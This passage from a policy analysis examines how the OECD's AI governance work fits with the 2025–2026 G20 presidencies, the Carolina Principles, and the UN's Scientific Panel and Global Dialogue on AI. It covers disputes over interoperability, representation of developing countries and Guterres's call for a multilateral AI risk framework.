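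There is less evidence of OECD work on AI for later G20 presidencies. Under South Africa in 2025, OECD representatives joined a meeting of research and innovation ministers, according to Science and Technology Daily's *G20 Ministers Meet to Promote Open, Inclusive Innovation* (2025). The discussions covered open innovation, biodiversity data and inclusion in science, so the article shows that the OECD attended but gives little evidence that it influenced AI policy.

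### The American presidency

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 with three themes, the first being to raise prosperity by "limiting regulatory burdens", according to the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). In *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, Sidiropoulos (2025) warned that the smaller agenda would abandon much of what earlier presidencies had done.

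Before G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

The ministers' final statement is milder than the American request. G20 (2026) ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". They did not rule out new bodies. They acknowledged the G20 AI Principles, which draw on the OECD's 2019 wording, but did not mention the OECD itself. Its staff may still have helped behind the scenes. Three months earlier, the G7's digital ministers had thanked the OECD by name.

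Ministers also agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments should apply existing sector rules where they can and write new ones only to fill gaps. At the meeting, ministers heard from executives of Nvidia, SpaceX, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

In their statement, the ministers said AI could help trading partners compare their standards and avoid duplicate testing. This is much the same aim as Cormann's regulatory interoperability, except that software would do some of the comparison that OECD staff now do by hand.

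Cormann is very unlikely to be invited to the G20 leaders' summit in Miami. Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) and other early reports did not single out the OECD. But 凤凰网's *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”？* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary, reported that the United States had invited only the leaders of sovereign states, which would exclude Cormann and the heads of other international organizations.

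### Does the American position help or hurt the OECD?

The White House's objection to new institutions could help the OECD, which has existed since 1961. If governments create no new body for AI, they will have to take any shared problems to the ones they already have. The OECD's AI tools also suit a government that dislikes outside control, because they are voluntary and leave each country's rules in place. The Carolina Principles endorse voluntary cooperation and the sharing of good practice. The United States, as a G7 member, was also party to the May declaration that commended the reporting framework.

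But the OECD's cycle starts with a request from a presidency. A host that wants fewer rules has less use for papers on how to align them, and if governments mostly apply existing sector law, there will be fewer new AI rules to connect. The distrust may also extend to existing bodies. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing alongside Sidiropoulos, noted that the US National Security Strategy blames multilateral institutions for "sovereignty-sapping intrusions". The Chinese commentary argued that a summit without the IMF and the World Bank loses expert data and a means of carrying out decisions, and the same reasoning applies to the OECD on AI.

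The second reading fits the evidence better for the G20 in 2026. Ministers produced a detailed text on AI without publicly crediting the OECD, and the host appears to have kept the OECD's head away from the summit. The G7 evidence points the other way, so the American position seems to have reduced demand for the OECD's work in the G20 but not in the G7.

The two presidencies of 2027 will test this further. The United States will chair the G7, where the Hiroshima framework has had its main political support, and could stop asking for updates. The United Kingdom will chair the G20. It helped organise the OECD's June event on AI tools, and the agenda listed a British minister as moderator of one panel, so it is more likely than the United States to give the OECD new work on AI.

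## How the OECD fits with the UN's AI bodies

The UN had already set up two AI institutions when the White House argued against new ones in September 2026. Both serve all 193 member states, including China and the many developing countries outside the OECD and GPAI. The OECD has publicly supported both, while asking the UN to build on the OECD's existing definitions and data.

### From an advisory body to the Geneva meeting

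UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023. It published an interim report that December and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Later that month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

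The UN Scientific Panel has 40 experts, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it five days later in Geneva, at the first UN Global Dialogue. The panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue lets governments, companies and civil society discuss it, but neither can make rules.

Sources disagree about how many countries and people were represented in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same figure, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The organiser's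 figure of 163 is probably the safest, because two other large digital events in Geneva that week may have inflated the higher totals. Even 163 is more than three times GPAI's membership.

### What the OECD offered in 2024

The advisory body's interim report listed 15 functions that international AI governance might need, from scientific assessment to enforcement. In March 2024 the OECD sent a reply that matched its existing work to each of them (OECD, 2024). The OECD's working party on AI governance, where national delegates sit, wrote the reply with the Secretariat and considered it at two meetings. Governments were therefore more involved in it than in an ordinary staff paper, but it is neither an act of the Council nor a statement by Cormann.

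The working party proposed a division of labour. It credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in building countries' capacity, using AI for social benefit and protecting international human rights law. It described the OECD as mainly a forum for expert analysis and sharing good practice, in collaboration with business.

The reply also suggested joint action for nine of the 15 functions. The table shows some of these offers and one function that had none.

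| Function the UN body proposed | Existing OECD work | Joint action offered |
|---|---|---|
| Review AI policies every six months | A database of national AI policies | Extend it to UN members not yet covered, possibly under shared branding |
| Scan for risks that cross borders | An expert group on AI futures | A place in the group for a UN representative |
| Classify AI models by risk | A 2022 framework for classifying AI systems | Joint workshops |
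| Build capacity | Toolkits and country reviews | Joint advice and training for governments |
| Enforce rules | The incidents monitor, and a complaints system for multinational companies | A second version of the monitor, developed with the UN |
| Respond to emergencies, including with off-switches | An expert group studying future risks | None |

The practical argument for offering a shared database was that national officials already answered an OECD survey on their AI policies every six months. Many of them would have had to give the same information again in a separate UN survey.

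The division of labour favours the OECD more than it first appears to. The UN would lead on human rights law and on training and development, which are expensive. The OECD would keep the definitions, classifications and databases that other bodies use to build their rules. The working party suggested that the UN's advisory body define "AI" more precisely, and pointed it to the OECD's definition.

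### The promised joint assessments

In September 2024, Cormann's deputy Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen and the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill announced an "enhanced collaboration" on AI governance. They met alongside the UN summit that adopted the Compact. According to the OECD announcement, the two organisations would focus on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. Knudsen said the OECD would contribute technical and analytical skills, and the UN would contribute its global reach. The announcement did not specify when a first assessment would appear or who would write it.

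In his Belgrade speech that December, Cormann told GPAI's members that the OECD was working closely with the UN and "supporting implementation of the Global Digital Compact", according to the OECD text. He did not mention the assessments.

No joint assessment appears to have been published. The OECD web page on its input to UN work on AI lists the 2024 reply, a 2026 submission and the OECD resources that the UN Scientific Panel cited, but no joint report. The page may be incomplete, and staff may have shared data or drafts privately, but a joint UN-OECD report would be an obvious thing to list. The most likely explanation is that the panel made the planned assessment redundant, since governments gave it much the same job less than a year later.

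### The 2026 submission

The OECD's AI division sent its submission to the UN Global Dialogue on 30 April 2026. Besides making the economic argument about fragmentation, the Secretariat said the Dialogue should connect and amplify existing efforts, and it warned against duplication three times in a few pages.

Asked what would make the Dialogue a success, the Secretariat hoped that governments would reach a shared understanding of basic concepts by drawing on "internationally agreed references". The references it listed were the OECD's own: its definition of an AI system, its description of the AI lifecycle, its framework for classifying systems and its common framework for reporting incidents. The Secretariat also wanted governments to base their discussions on evidence, and offered the OECD's data to support them.

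The OECD Secretariat also wrote in its submission that the Dialogue's value lies in bringing existing policy discussions to "a wider global audience". The UN's main role would then be to distribute work done elsewhere. The Secretariat called for broad participation in the Dialogue and said the OECD looked forward to taking part, but it proposed no way for countries outside the OECD to amend the definitions they would receive.

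The worry about duplication is reasonable, and the UN's own figures support it. At the closing session in Geneva, a senior UNESCO official reported that 66 UN bodies had 623 AI initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one body, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript. If the UN has trouble coordinating its own agencies, a second set of AI definitions and databases could easily make the duplication worse.

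The UN's description of the Dialogue was also close to what the OECD wanted. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and co-chair of the Dialogue, described it beforehand as a universal forum. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* adds that it aimed to connect existing initiatives.

### What the panel and the co-chairs took from the OECD

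The OECD says the panel's preliminary report referred to several OECD resources: the AI Index, the incidents monitor, the online AI policy observatory and GPAI. This is good evidence that the panel finds the OECD's data useful, but much weaker evidence that UN members accept the OECD as the source of shared terms, because scientists can cite a database without endorsing its operator's rules.

The panel also partly supported Cormann's concern about fragmentation. One of its members, Bilge Demirköz, told a session in Geneva that the panel had documented 40 governance models and sets of ethical guidelines. It found that they were highly fragmented and rarely tested, and that the companies developing the AI usually did any testing themselves. She added that developing countries are harmed most. Her remarks are in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, another automatic transcript.

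In their summary of the Dialogue, the co-chairs identified four areas where views were converging: AI's promise weighed against its risks, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights (especially children's), and international cooperation. On cooperation, they called for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and for existing initiatives to complement one another better, according to the UN Innovation Network's abstract, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

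The co-chairs' wording is very close to the Secretariat's own. But they also wrote that the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring countries together for this work. They endorsed interoperability without saying whose terms countries should use, and their summary is not binding.

### Who should set the shared terms

Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session on interoperability, warned that it "must not mean regulatory uniformity". Brazil's Eugênio Garcia said almost the same thing later that morning. Indonesia's communications minister asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" and summed up her position as "capacity before compliance".

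None of this contradicts Cormann or Sheehan, neither of whom wants identical rules everywhere. Gill told the same session that the UN did not want a single model either. A few speakers wanted more uniformity, including Leonardo Cervera Navas, an EU data protection official, who compared AI to civil aviation and called for the same basic safety and ethical rules everywhere. But most governments seemed comfortable with different national rules that share some common parts, and the argument was about who writes those parts.

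Pakistan's delegate made the sharpest objection, saying that interoperability should not let "the rules of a few" become binding on the many. Pakistan wanted countries to develop safety norms through the UN, as equals. Bangladesh made a similar complaint. Guterres took the same side in Shanghai that month, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). The case also has academic support. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) devotes a chapter to why the UN must lead.

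On Gill's account, fragmentation can harm poorer countries, and so can the way others fix it. Like the OECD Secretariat, he worried about compliance costs. He also warned that states with little regulatory capacity may have to adopt dominant frameworks that don't suit them or risk losing access to data, trade and investment.

Bogantes cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. The same number appears in the advisory body's 2024 final report, as a count of countries that had joined none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven included the OECD AI Principles, the G20 AI Principles and a GPAI declaration.

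If the panel relied on that count, it relied on a measure of signatures, not influence. A government could sign all seven texts without influencing any of them. But the count is still awkward for the OECD, because GPAI's growth has not yet reached the countries that the complaint is about. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined GPAI since the 2024 merger, and neither could have been among the 118, because Malta already adhered to the OECD AI Principles and Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20.

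China's absence from the OECD and GPAI is a different problem. Bogantes said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. China's share was about a third. China backed the OECD's values through the G20 in 2019, but it takes no part in GPAI's work on newer matters such as incident reports. The UN is the obvious place to involve China in that work.

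### How far the OECD's answer goes

The OECD can point to GPAI's equal terms for countries outside the OECD and to its networks of outside experts. It also has the AI Policy Toolkit of June 2026, an online guide for governments writing or improving AI policies. According to the OECD submission, people from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean helped develop it in workshops, where they identified common difficulties, useful examples and the resources governments lack. Officials from Costa Rica and Niger took part in an earlier forum on the toolkit, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*.

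This probably makes the toolkit more useful. A ministry with three people working on AI needs different advice from one with 300, and the workshops let the OECD hear that directly. The guidance is also non-prescriptive, so governments can take what suits them.

The toolkit, which Cormann described in Belgrade as an "implementation toolkit" for the OECD AI Principles, measures how closely a country's policies match them. Workshop participants could influence the advice on putting the Principles into practice, but not the Principles themselves, which only the OECD Council can change. Niger has no seat on the Council, and Brazil has no vote on it, although Brazil has adopted the Principles and belongs to GPAI.

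In its submission, the Secretariat treats under-representation mostly as a shortage of capacity. It argues that meaningful participation requires the knowledge to engage, and recommends development aid, better statistics and support for local institutions. Much of this is right, since a delegation without technical staff will struggle to use a vote well. The OECD's answer is fairly good on consultation, but Pakistan and Bangladesh were complaining about decision-making power, which training doesn't supply.

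Control over the OECD's texts matters even though they are voluntary. A country that dislikes the OECD's definition can ignore it in domestic law, but the definition is now part of the EU's AI Act, so a software firm in Bangladesh that sells to European customers has to work with it whether or not Bangladesh had any say.

The UN's claim to be more representative also has limits. Every member state has a seat, but the right people may not be able to use it. One speaker in Geneva was standing in for a colleague from an Indian research centre who couldn't get a visa in time. Speakers typically had a few minutes each. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to stress the need for financing to back governments' commitments, and also called for measurable progress on them. Neither a universal forum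 nor an online toolkit provides much financing or measurable progress.

OECD members differed in how they defended the OECD's role. Germany named the OECD AI Principles as a foundation for the Dialogue, along with texts and programmes from two UN agencies. Australia wanted to build on existing work, including GPAI and the Hiroshima Process. France praised the OECD's work but said UN organisations must play a leading part in drafting common safety and security standards. Costa Rica, whose representative gave the warning about uniformity, is also an OECD member.

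### Two ways to share the work

Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser who has chaired the OECD's digital policy committee, said Japan was comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and that the two sides had found many more similarities than gaps. This approach avoids some of the dispute because each side keeps its own text.

Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the same panel that his firm had tried to use AI to map rules onto one another and found it hard. For example, he said, an international standard uses "transparency" to mean that a model is explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it involves supplying evidence such as system logs. A useful map therefore has to compare individual requirements, which takes far more work than matching headings.

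Costa Rica proposed a common minimum instead. Before the next Dialogue, it wants countries to make progress on shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of testing AI in many languages. It also wants them to prepare for mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates. Mutual recognition goes further than the interoperability Cormann has argued for.

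The OECD has published work on terminology, risk classification and incident reporting. It could offer these texts to the UN as drafts to which any member state may propose changes. This would be slower than asking countries to adopt them as they stand, and some wording that OECD members like might be removed. But it would address the complaint about power much better than another round of workshops. The G20 did something similar on a small scale when it based its AI principles on the OECD's.

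### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

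The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods for verifying their risks. He also said the companies that build these systems must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The OECD could help with part of this. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and the OECD's common reporting framework already sets out what countries might record about an incident. The OECD is less equipped for independent oversight. The Hiroshima reporting framework relies on companies' own accounts, and nothing in the OECD's voluntary tools would let an outside inspector test a model against its developer's wishes.

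As of early December, less than two weeks after the call, there was no known public response from Cormann or the OECD. The OECD's earlier submissions suggest that it would welcome shared methods and offer its own as a starting point. It would probably be more cautious about a new oversight body, especially because the United States, one of its largest members, opposes new AI institutions.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. The second UN Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. It is the only session scheduled before the year is up.
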